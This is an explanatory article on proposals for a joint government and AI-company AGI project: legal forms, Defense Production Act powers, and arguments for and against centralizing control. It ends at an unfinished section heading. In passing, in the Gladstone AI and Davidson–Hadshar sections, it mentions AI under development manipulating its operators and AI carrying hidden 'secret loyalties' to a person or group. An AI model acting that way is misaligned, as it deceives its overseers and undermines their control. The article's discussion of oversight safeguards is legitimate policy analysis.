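# A joint AGI project run by AI company leaders and government officials: who would control it

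## What a joint AGI project would be

A joint AGI project is a proposed single effort in which government officials and the heads of leading AI companies would build artificial general intelligence together and share control of it. No such project exists as of December 2026. A congressional commission recommended something close to it in 2024, and researchers, officials and company leaders have since proposed rival versions that have little in common beyond the goal.

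### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, but definitions vary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) requires human-level ability "in all cognitive areas", which is stricter because an AI that fell short in one area would not qualify.

A project with "AGI" in its name may aim to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best people in every field. Many plans treat superintelligence as the next step after AGI, because an AI that can do the work of AI researchers can help build its successor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a US national project that would aim from the start at systems far smarter than human experts.

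A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. (The US national laboratories are something else, research sites that belong to the Department of Energy.)

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Producing the file takes months and a great many specialized chips, but copying it is quick. Anyone with a copy can run the model without asking the developer, and can also train it further to change its behavior. Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, can't be copied. It sits in data centers and limits how many copies of a model can work at once.

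Suppose a project holds the weights of an AGI and enough compute to run, say, a million copies, each as useful as a skilled professional. A general or chief executive who wants a million people to do something has to recruit and pay them, and some will refuse, leak or quit. The people who control the weights and data centers would have much less of this trouble, because they choose the copies' instructions. Training might make the model refuse some orders, but the same people direct the training. Depending on who has access and authority, a dozen people could hold all of this control. A project could in principle give control of the weights to one group and the compute to another, since neither is much use without the other.

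Barnett and Scher, who want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI worldwide, concede that under their own preferred policy, centralized control of compute "poses a major risk of authoritarian control". Security is a reason for government involvement, though. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that keeping model weights safe from determined foreign governments may be impossible without government help.

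### Five legal forms

"Joint" leaves the legal arrangement wide open. Barnett and Scher allow that Washington might merge all domestic frontier development into one effort (centralization), champion a single developer, or settle for something softer. Any of these could take several legal forms:

- Defense contractor relationship: the government pays a lab to build AGI, much as it pays an aircraft maker to build a fighter. The lab owns the weights and employs the researchers. The government gets a license to use what it paid for, and the contract determines how broad that license is.
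- Joint venture: the labs and the government set up a new entity and each own part of it. The venture owns the weights it trains. Researchers either join its payroll or come on loan from the labs. The founding agreement has to settle who keeps a copy of the weights if the partners split up.
- Government agency: the state owns the weights. It can employ the researchers directly, though it need not. At Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project, the University of California employed the scientists under a government contract.
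- Minority state shareholding: the company owns the weights and employs everyone, and the state owns a slice of the company, perhaps with a board seat or a veto. The Pentagon already buys stakes in private companies. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reported in June that a Senate panel wanted limits on the practice and a board to oversee it.
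- Private firms under orders: the companies own the weights and employ the researchers, exactly as before. The president tells them what to supply, to whom and in what order.

Nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company, is one way to set up the project as a government agency. Soft nationalization is a looser term for the state gaining control over private labs through contracts, shareholdings, rules, orders or pressure while the labs remain privately owned.

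The legal owner of the model's weights may not have full control over their use. A contractor might own the weights outright, but if the only data center cleared to run them is on a military base, the officer who controls the base has considerable influence over how they are used. Likewise, an agency that owns everything may depend on a few scientists from one lab who understand how the model works and could quit.

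### What the Defense Production Act allows

The president's best-known tool for directing private firms to serve national defense is the Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Former senator Phil Gramm called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". Nadia Schadlow quotes him in an essay for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, along with a retired congressman who thought that virtually nobody, himself included, understood the act.

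Three of the act's seven original parts, called titles, remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research staff of Congress. The original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, as Nicastro (2024), an analyst at the service, told a House subcommittee. The act is therefore poorly suited to seizing a lab or its weights, but the government can use it to direct a lab that someone else owns.

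Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require firms to accept defense contracts and perform them ahead of all other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Firms that refuse can face criminal penalties.

Title III of the Defense Production Act provides money through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Much of the act's ordinary use is like the funding of up to $150 million for oil refineries that the Department of Energy announced in October in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

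Title VII contains the act's definitions and a power to gather information. President Biden used that power in 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results, but his successor rescinded the order. Two lesser-known provisions of Title VII would suit a joint project. As the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains, the president can set up voluntary agreements with private industry and establish a pool of executives whom the government may call into service. Neither provision compels anyone to take part. Rival labs that pooled their research would normally risk antitrust suits, but the act gives firms in these voluntary agreements a defense against them.

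*A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy group at Georgetown University, stresses that the Defense Production Act reaches well past "commandeering" and that its application to AI "can be substantial". In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), which raised the practical question of how far the commandeering power extends.

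In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government's legal position depends on what it demands. Priority orders, in which the government buys the same product as every other customer but goes to the front of the queue, are settled law.

The government would find it harder to force a sale on terms the developer refuses. If a lab sells a model only with a ban on certain military uses, the government can argue that removing the ban changes the contract but not the model's weights, and that the allocation power lets the president attach whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The lab can answer that the restrictions are part of the product and that it sells no unrestricted version. A Commerce Department regulation helps the lab a little, because firms may by default reject orders for items they do not supply,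 but the department can override that default. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government in this dispute.

The government would have a weaker legal case for ordering a company to retrain a model to remove safeguards from the weights themselves, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. It could point to the act's definition of "services", which covers the development of critical technology. But courts have lately been skeptical when agencies claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes (lawyers call this the major questions doctrine). During the FBI's campaign in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge refused the government's request in one case, although the FBI was relying on a different and weaker law. A company could also argue that training a model is a form of expression,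 which the state may not dictate, but that free-speech argument is unsettled.

For a joint AGI project, though, the act's most important use is probably allocating compute. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might direct so much of the country's computing power to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would effectively ban rivals without nationalizing any company. The act, read literally, seems to permit it. Before diverting a material from the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the need cannot be met otherwise without seriously disrupting the normal market. Advanced AI chips might well meet these conditions.

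Past practice offers much less support than the text. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The main modern exception was during the coronavirus pandemic, when two administrations redirected medical supplies, a much smaller step than closing down an industry's research. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the feasibility contested, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts, and that seems right.

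Most of the act's powers are due to expire on December 11, 2026. A stopgap funding bill moved the date from September 30, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. A separate bill, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would renew the act to 2031 and confine priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It had no Senate counterpart as of mid-August. The Congressional Research Service judges that the new limits could restrict the president. They may have little effect, though, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

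### Where frontier development stands in late 2026

Private firms build the American frontier models. They also hand a growing share of the research to the models themselves.

Some of the strongest models are never released to the public. A lab can use a model internally without selling it, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that the danger can begin at that stage, because thieves could steal the weights or the developers could misuse the model. Exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most capable AI, can therefore arise inside a private company, and a joint project would change who those people are.

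The government's role is growing, but it stops well short of shared control. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported the same day that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described a federal framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.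 None of these measures gives the government ownership of model weights or a role in deciding what the labs train.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, is the existing federal program that people most easily mistake for an AGI project. The order compares the effort "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, and McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that members of the administration compared its scale to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program.

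The official text, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a more modest project. The Secretary of Energy runs the mission, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. The mission's core is a shared computing platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific datasets, AI agents and automated laboratories. The Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors, and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them.

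The order sets up a science program. Its stated purpose is to speed up the application of AI to scientific discovery, and it calls for specialized models for particular sciences. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it. Companies take part as outside partners, under research agreements and intellectual property rules, and the government gains no say over what a frontier lab trains or releases. The order provides no money of its own, and the main work depends on what Congress appropriates.

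It could still matter to a later AGI project. The platform has to support large-scale model training under classified-grade security, and the order tells the Energy Department to write standard model-sharing agreements and vet outside users. A joint project would need all of these, and the Energy Department would at least have started on them.

The order does not address how officials and lab leaders would govern an AGI together. Three questions remain open: who would have the final say when the two sides disagree, what power each would gain over the other and over everyone outside the project, and what designs exist for dividing control among the few people in charge or holding them to rules.

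## The case for putting the government in charge

Two camps with little else in common want the American government in charge of the most advanced AI. National security thinkers expect superintelligence to be a weapon, and they don't believe a private company can guard it or should control it. Advocates of public ownership object to a few very rich people owning a technology that everyone else may come to depend on. The security camp wants AGI built soon, while some advocates of public ownership would rather nobody tried to build it.

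### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the security argument in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He mainly forecasts that Washington will step in once officials understand what the labs are building, whether or not anyone approves, but he also gives reasons why it should.

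The simplest argument for government control is that it would help protect model weights from theft. Aschenbrenner thinks that once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority, a private company probably can't keep them safe. Protecting them would take extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work inside the sealed rooms that officials use for classified material, less freedom to quit, and physical security for the data centers. A company could impose some of this on its staff, but the intelligence services would have to supply the rest. He considers the risk of theft a sufficient reason by itself. If a rival can copy an American lab's model, the lab loses its lead, and its safety work doesn't make the rival any more careful.

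His next reason is that superintelligence would be the most powerful military weapon in existence, at least at first, and democracies put their weapons under elected governments. He writes that it "should not be under the unilateral command of a random CEO". He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the employees' help because AI would already have replaced most of them.

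Aschenbrenner's reply to people who fear the state more than companies is that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but laws, courts, norms and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent it. He adds that nobody tries to check the state's nuclear arsenal by giving private companies arsenals of their own. The labs' special governance structures, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

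Finally, Aschenbrenner thinks commercial rivals can't slow down for safety when they need to. Suppose the best American lab is six months ahead of its Chinese rival but only one month ahead of the next American lab. If it pauses for three months to fix a safety problem, it loses its lead at home, so it probably won't pause. A merged project would have no domestic rival, so it could spend three of its six months on safety and still be ahead of China. He doubts that regulation could solve this problem. He expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do the AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. He thinks hard decisions would then come weekly and rest on ambiguous data, as in a war.

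Aschenbrenner thinks the government's relationship with the labs might look like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that the cloud companies, the labs and the government might set up a joint venture. He doesn't expect the army to move into the labs. The labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into the national effort, which he compares to the safety commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The government would keep the military uses for itself, and companies would later sell civilian versions, as Boeing did when it turned its bomber work into the 707 airliner. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes this as a call for "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". That overstates it, because Aschenbrenner allows for literal nationalization but expects something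 softer.

He doesn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president and Congress didn't know about, so he suggests in a footnote that the Senate should confirm the AGI project's key officials. He thinks Congress will have to be involved anyway, to appropriate trillions of dollars and to provide checks and balances. He isn't confident that a government project would be competent. Near the end he asks how the project will be organized and what a sane chain of command looks like, and says "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out".

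The argument from theft seems the strongest of the three, but it establishes only that labs need the state's protection. Defense contractors already work under clearances and inspections while keeping their own management. Aschenbrenner could reply that his project might look like that, and it might. But his forecast then covers everything from a Lockheed-style contract to researchers on the military payroll, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

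The argument about slowing down has a bigger weakness, because merging the labs ends the race at home but not the race with China. In Aschenbrenner's own illustration, the project's leaders are weighing a three-month delay for safety when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A merger doesn't make that decision much easier. The labs might also coordinate to some extent without merging, through voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.

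### How the forecast has done

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He expected the intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030.

The technical and economic half of the forecast has held up well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker writer Stephen Witt, who credits the 2024 essay with four correct predictions: AI infrastructure spending on the scale of the US defense budget, Chinese spies targeting the labs, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes an investor letter of November 24, 2026, in which Aschenbrenner argued that AI has begun accelerating its own development and that roughly three years of progress could happen in 2027.

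Aschenbrenner has a large financial stake in this. His hedge fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. In 2024, Axios cautioned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that he was an AI investor and that his view of AGI was a minority one in the industry. The caution about his interests still applies, but the one about his minority view is weaker now, given how the predictions turned out.

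Aschenbrenner's political forecast has been less accurate so far, though it runs until 2028. The government has moved closer to the labs. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*, the administration was dictating by July which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord that the company heads signed in September was voluntary in roughly the sense Aschenbrenner implied by putting the word in quotation marks. But the labs haven't merged or formed a joint venture, and no team of researchers has moved to a secure site. OpenAI and Anthropic each filed in June to sell shares to the public, which is close to the opposite of what he predicted. The enormous infrastructure spending did arrive, but mostly from private companies rather than Congress.

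Aschenbrenner also expected a different trigger. He thought officials would act after a terrifying demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs, but the sharpest clash of 2026 was over what the military could do with the models. Anthropic wanted guarantees that its AI would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.

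That episode also led to the most surprising endorsement of government control, which came from Altman, whose company exists to build AGI. While answering the public's questions about the deal on X the following weekend, he said it might be better if the government built AGI. But he was defending a military contract to a hostile audience, admitted that the optics didn't look good, and offered no plan for handing anything over. OpenAI filed to go public about three months later, which is probably better evidence of his intentions.

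### The commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the idea had official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is for lawmakers to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, and they named this recommendation among the ten most important of its 32.

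The commissioners define AGI as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine could meet the first condition by matching people, but the second describes something closer to superintelligence. Congress would therefore be paying for a race to a much more dangerous system than the word AGI usually suggests.

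They proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also proposed that the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem. DX is the higher of the two ratings for priority orders under the Defense Production Act, so chips and power equipment for the project would come before almost everything else.

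The recommendation doesn't say who would run the program, who would oversee them, or what would happen once they had an AGI. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would entail, Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed it, said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. That's a fair point, but using contracts doesn't settle who would control the project.

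When Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks and said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer addresses who should have AGI, but who built it matters much less if nobody can control it.

### Gladstone AI's plan

Harris and Harris (2025) give the most detailed version of the security case in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which they wrote for the firm Gladstone AI. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers.

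They conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. They also make a legal point that Aschenbrenner doesn't. American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies do so freely, so Beijing may know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does. Faster American research could therefore strengthen China first. In the scenario that worries them most, a US lab gets close to superintelligence, and Chinese agents steal what they need to reproduce it, then quietly sabotage the lab so that it never finishes.

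It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because many of the interviewees are anonymous and some passages are blacked out. The public cases cited, such as that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, show that the threat is real, but not that every lab has been breached.

If Harris and Harris are right, the project should secure the labs before it speeds up research, and it should actively delay China's progress throughout. They say that a national project can't be separated from offensive intelligence operations. A lab head who joined would therefore be joining a covert campaign against a rival power, not just signing a supply contract. They also want better security at the existing labs even if the national project never happens, which further suggests that the case for protecting labs doesn't depend on the case for running them.

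If one department has to oversee the project, Harris and Harris think it should probably be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nonproliferation. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, didn't think the government would run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore want the labs to build the AI while officials supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI systems, and the integrity of the chain of command.

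Funding is another argument for government control. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of all federal discretionary spending, and a secure project would cost significantly more. Harris and Harris would let private investors earn returns on any models that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, AI control and oversight, because investors won't. When the labs merged, they might split the revenue according to their market values. Harris and Harris admit that this arrangement carries a real risk of regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to oversee them.

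Oversight is where the report goes furthest beyond Aschenbrenner. Harris and Harris think that the usual checks and balances would fail against superintelligence, whoever built it. A political appointee with a four-year term who happened to oversee the project might end up with more power than any leader in history. They don't think that choosing good people is enough, partly because an AI under development might learn to manipulate its operators. They want several safeguards in place before anyone needs them:

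- Someone must be able to halt development after a serious security breach, after evidence that people couldn't control the next system, or when oversight itself is failing.
- Overseers must talk directly to the researchers. Both officials and researchers complained to the authors that some labs' policy teams filter what the government hears.
- Researchers need whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems.
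- Once a model becomes persuasive enough, no team member should be allowed to question it alone.

These safeguards would take time to design and would slow the work down. The security plan also depends on very few people knowing the project's secrets, and more overseers would mean more people who could leak them.

Harris and Harris use the nuclear chain of command as a model for easing this tension. They note that in some circumstances base commanders or similar officers already have authority to launch nuclear weapons, subject to further checks, so that they can respond in time. A superintelligence project could similarly settle in advance which decisions operators may make on the spot and which must go to someone with more democratic accountability.

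Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misleading AI policy, and Harris and Harris give an example of how the comparison with nuclear launch controls fails. A nuclear crew can choose roughly where to aim and whether to launch, but a person typing instructions to a superintelligence can ask for almost anything. The project would therefore need some way to check the instructions themselves, which a two-key system doesn't do. Harris and Harris don't have a method for this. They also leave open how many people should have to approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and who would test the overseers for corruption or duress.

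### Public ownership

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) also argues for government control, but because he sees the companies' owners as the danger. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says that it can't stay in the hands of oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. He opens with a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman treats these figures as the amount of harm that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to do. That's a hostile reading of a threshold for government action, but it raises the question of why a company should be drafting the threshold.

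Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. Three days later, in a longer version titled *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he clarified that the owners should get nothing. He calls the matter "a sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act as the law the government could use. The obvious obstacle is the Constitution, which requires fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

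Ackerman had worked through some of the legal difficulty a year earlier in his newsletter essay *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He acknowledged that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952 and that the act's requisition power had lapsed, so he proposed waiting for the AI bubble to burst. When the companies came to Washington for rescue, the government could dictate contract prices just short of confiscation or put the companies into receivership. If AI is as vital to national security as the industry's executives say, he argued, it is too important for them to own.

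He also suggested that Congress restore the requisition power when it renewed the act. The renewal bill that a House committee approved in April would narrow the president's powers instead.

Security expert Bruce Schneier and his frequent co-author Nathan Sanders also start from a crash in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), but they give a more practical account of what would follow. They argue that the two labs may never earn a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, go out of date within months, and compete with free Chinese and open-source models that lag only slightly behind. If investors give up on the labs, they argue, the government should take them over.

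Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Congress would oversee the research side, which would run much like a national laboratory. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. Executives and investors would get no large exit payouts, and star researchers would earn something like civil service pay or leave. The public would get open and transparent models that served democratic values and not advertisers.

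This plan has little to do with building AGI, which Schneier and Sanders call a "fanciful and anti-social goal". They want public labs to limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, whereas the security camp wants a race. One project also could not easily satisfy both sides on openness, since Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to be transparent, while Aschenbrenner would lock away the weights and the researchers. Schneier and Sanders would let unhappy researchers go elsewhere, but Aschenbrenner would make it harder for them to leave because they know the secrets.

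Unlike the security argument, the public-ownership argument also depends on timing. Neither lab has failed so far. If both stay solvent, Schneier and Sanders's condition will never be met, and the moment of weakness Ackerman was counting on will never come.

### Which part of the government

Both camps explain at length why private control is dangerous but say much less about who in the government would make the decisions. Aschenbrenner calls the question unsolved, and the commission left it to the executive branch. Ackerman conceded in 2025 that he had no full program. Schneier and Sanders want democratic control through Congress, but they don't say who would make daily decisions about what a model may do, a job Congress is badly suited to. Harris and Harris come closest to an answer, though much of it is a list of questions.

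In October 2026, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its job includes reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). If a joint project had existed that month, the labs would have been dealing with several rival factions of the government at once. Aschenbrenner's remedy wouldn't have helped much, because Clayton and Bessent both hold posts that already require Senate confirmation.

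Outsiders would also have struggled to see what was happening. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process between the White House and the companies, many of whose details were confidential, that could shape how the companies develop advanced AI. The government's AI testers sit in a division of the Commerce Department that is supposed to be independent. By November the White House had asked them to report informally to one of its offices, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story. A joint project would depend on such testers to raise the alarm, and they might have to raise it about their new supervisors.

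Aschenbrenner's trust in institutions relies on generals who refuse illegal orders. But he also expects AI to replace most lab employees, which is why he thinks a chief executive could stage a coup without their help. The same reasoning applies to the government. If AI systems do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, a president or project director would need far fewer people to carry out an illegal order, which leaves fewer who could refuse. Aschenbrenner makes the point about chief executives in a footnote and doesn't extend it to the officials he would put in their place.

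## The case against a single national project

Moving control of AGI from a chief executive to a government office changes who holds the power without reducing it. Most opponents of a national project start from this objection but reach incompatible conclusions. Some want several independent developers to continue, so that none can dominate the others. Others think the race to build AGI is the danger, and want governments to stop it whether the competitors are companies or countries.

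### One project or several

The fullest comparison of a single project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress. Davidson and Hadshar use "Western" to mean mostly American. Centralizing could mean merging the existing efforts or shutting down all but the leader, and they expect the government to work closely with AGI developers whether or not that happens.

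A single project would have no domestic rival to race against, which was one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a merger. Davidson and Hadshar expect a smaller benefit, because regulation could also restrain several labs and competition sometimes improves safety. Competing labs have a motive to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

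A merger could help or hurt the US in its race with China. Pooling American compute might lengthen the US lead enough to let the project slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own efforts, and might do it more efficiently. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. It could also provoke China into slowing the US down by force, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the merger to the public as the way to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment would be politically hard, even with a longer lead. That would undermine Aschenbrenner's plan, which is to use part of the lead to work on safety.

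A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best security. It would also be a much more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it grew larger than all the labs it replaced combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Davidson and Hadshar think the model weights would be harder to steal, but that attackers would have more reason to try. The added protection would help most against weaker attackers. China has more resources than almost anyone else and would have a stronger motive than before, so a merger might do little to keep it out.

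Concentration of power is the one area where they are fairly sure of the direction, though not of the size. Centralizing would concentrate power by three routes:

- No rivals. The project would command more resources than any one lab does now, and few outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. If someone built a secret loyalty into the AI, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, there would be fewer people able to find it.
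- Less public access. Companies that compete sell their best systems soon and cheaply, because otherwise customers go elsewhere. A project without competitors could keep its best AI to itself and lose much less by doing so.
- Closer integration with the government. There is only one president, with limited time. Several labs would each get a little of the president's attention, while a single project would get a lot of it, along with more of the state's other resources. The project and the government would become less independent of each other.

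Davidson and Hadshar find it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They acknowledge that a single project could be designed with safeguards. But those safeguards would be policies that someone could reverse, whereas rival developers check each other because they need to survive. Davidson and Hadshar think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen.

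They also argue that a merger is not inevitable. Rising training costs would reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, the market could support at least two developers. The leading lab might pull so far ahead that the others became irrelevant, but the government could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make that lab sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, which would cap the lead. The government can also be heavily involved through contracts without merging the labs.

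Critics of a single project have so far been right that it was not inevitable, since the American labs remain separate at the end of 2026. The routes to concentration look less clear-cut, because access to models can narrow without a merger. The White House began deciding who could use new models while there were still several labs. Competition also had mixed effects in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Because there were several labs, Anthropic could refuse the military's terms without ending frontier research, but OpenAI quickly took the military's business, which made the refusal matter less to the government.

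Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thinks that power is already concentrating without a national project. In Konwinski (2026), *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he argues that worries about safety are gradually leaving a few private firms in control of access to the most advanced AI research. He takes the risks seriously and doesn't want unconditional openness. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete. If he is right, the fair comparison is between one dominant project and three or four dominant companies. Staying separate would then have a smaller benefit than Davidson and Hadshar's diagram of many independent centers of power suggests, but still some, because three companies can expose each other.

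### What the critics answered

Readers raised several objections when the note came out, and some of them are strong.

One argument for having fewer projects is that each one is another chance to build a catastrophic AGI. If each project independently had a 5 percent chance of producing a disastrous system, five projects would have about a 23 percent chance of producing at least one. If a single misaligned AI is enough to ruin everything, the safety of the other four systems doesn't help.

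The arithmetic is right only if each project's risk of failure is independent of the others'. The leading labs use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people, so they could easily share the same blind spot. In that case, five projects would be little worse than one. A single project also takes the risk again each time it trains a new generation of models. The objection does show that several developers need a common minimum standard, because the most careless of them may determine the outcome.

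The same reasoning applies to theft. One reader pointed out that a group of labs is only as secure as its weakest member, and that more projects mean more people who know the secrets. Davidson and Hadshar assumed the government could secure several labs if it wanted to, but admitted they weren't experts. Gladstone AI's claim that China has already infiltrated every frontier lab may be overstated, but nobody has yet shown that several private labs can be secured against a determined state.

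Critics also disagreed about whether centralizing would slow AI progress. One thought it would do so massively, and cited nuclear fusion. In the 1960s many groups worked on fusion and learned quickly. Then one faction won most of the public money for a single type of reactor, and progress was very slow for decades. Another reader answered that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, so centralization was probably a result of the difficulty, not its cause. The Manhattan Project doesn't resolve the disagreement, because almost no one in the West was building a bomb beforehand, and a project that starts a field will speed it up.

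Another critic assumed that a merged project would be faster. The critic argued that the two arrangements should be compared at the same level of capability, not on the same date, because the danger depends on how capable the AI is. Several separate projects would reach a given level later than a merged one, which would give everyone more time to prepare.

If government bureaucracy would make a national project sluggish, that is an argument for the project to anyone who wants to slow AI down, at least as long as China doesn't overtake it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that developers who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down could choose a better balance between safety and speed in a unified project. However, it proposes a global project under continuing restrictions, and a national one would still have a foreign rival.

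The deepest objection to this case is that power concentrated in a few people's hands is a problem only if humans keep control of the AI. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, below 10 percent. Someone who thinks it's 50 percent would probably accept more concentrated power in exchange for even a modest gain in safety. Davidson and Hadshar list this among the ways their conclusion could be wrong and say they hadn't modeled the trade-off. How to weigh the two risks is probably their main disagreement with many supporters of a merger. The remaining points, about security and racing, matter mostly because they affect that trade-off.

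A more practical worry is who would be in charge. A single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competing companies. One reader who had been drafting a similar piece stopped weighing the benefits after considering whom the administration at the time might appoint to lead the project.

### A project that only pre-trains

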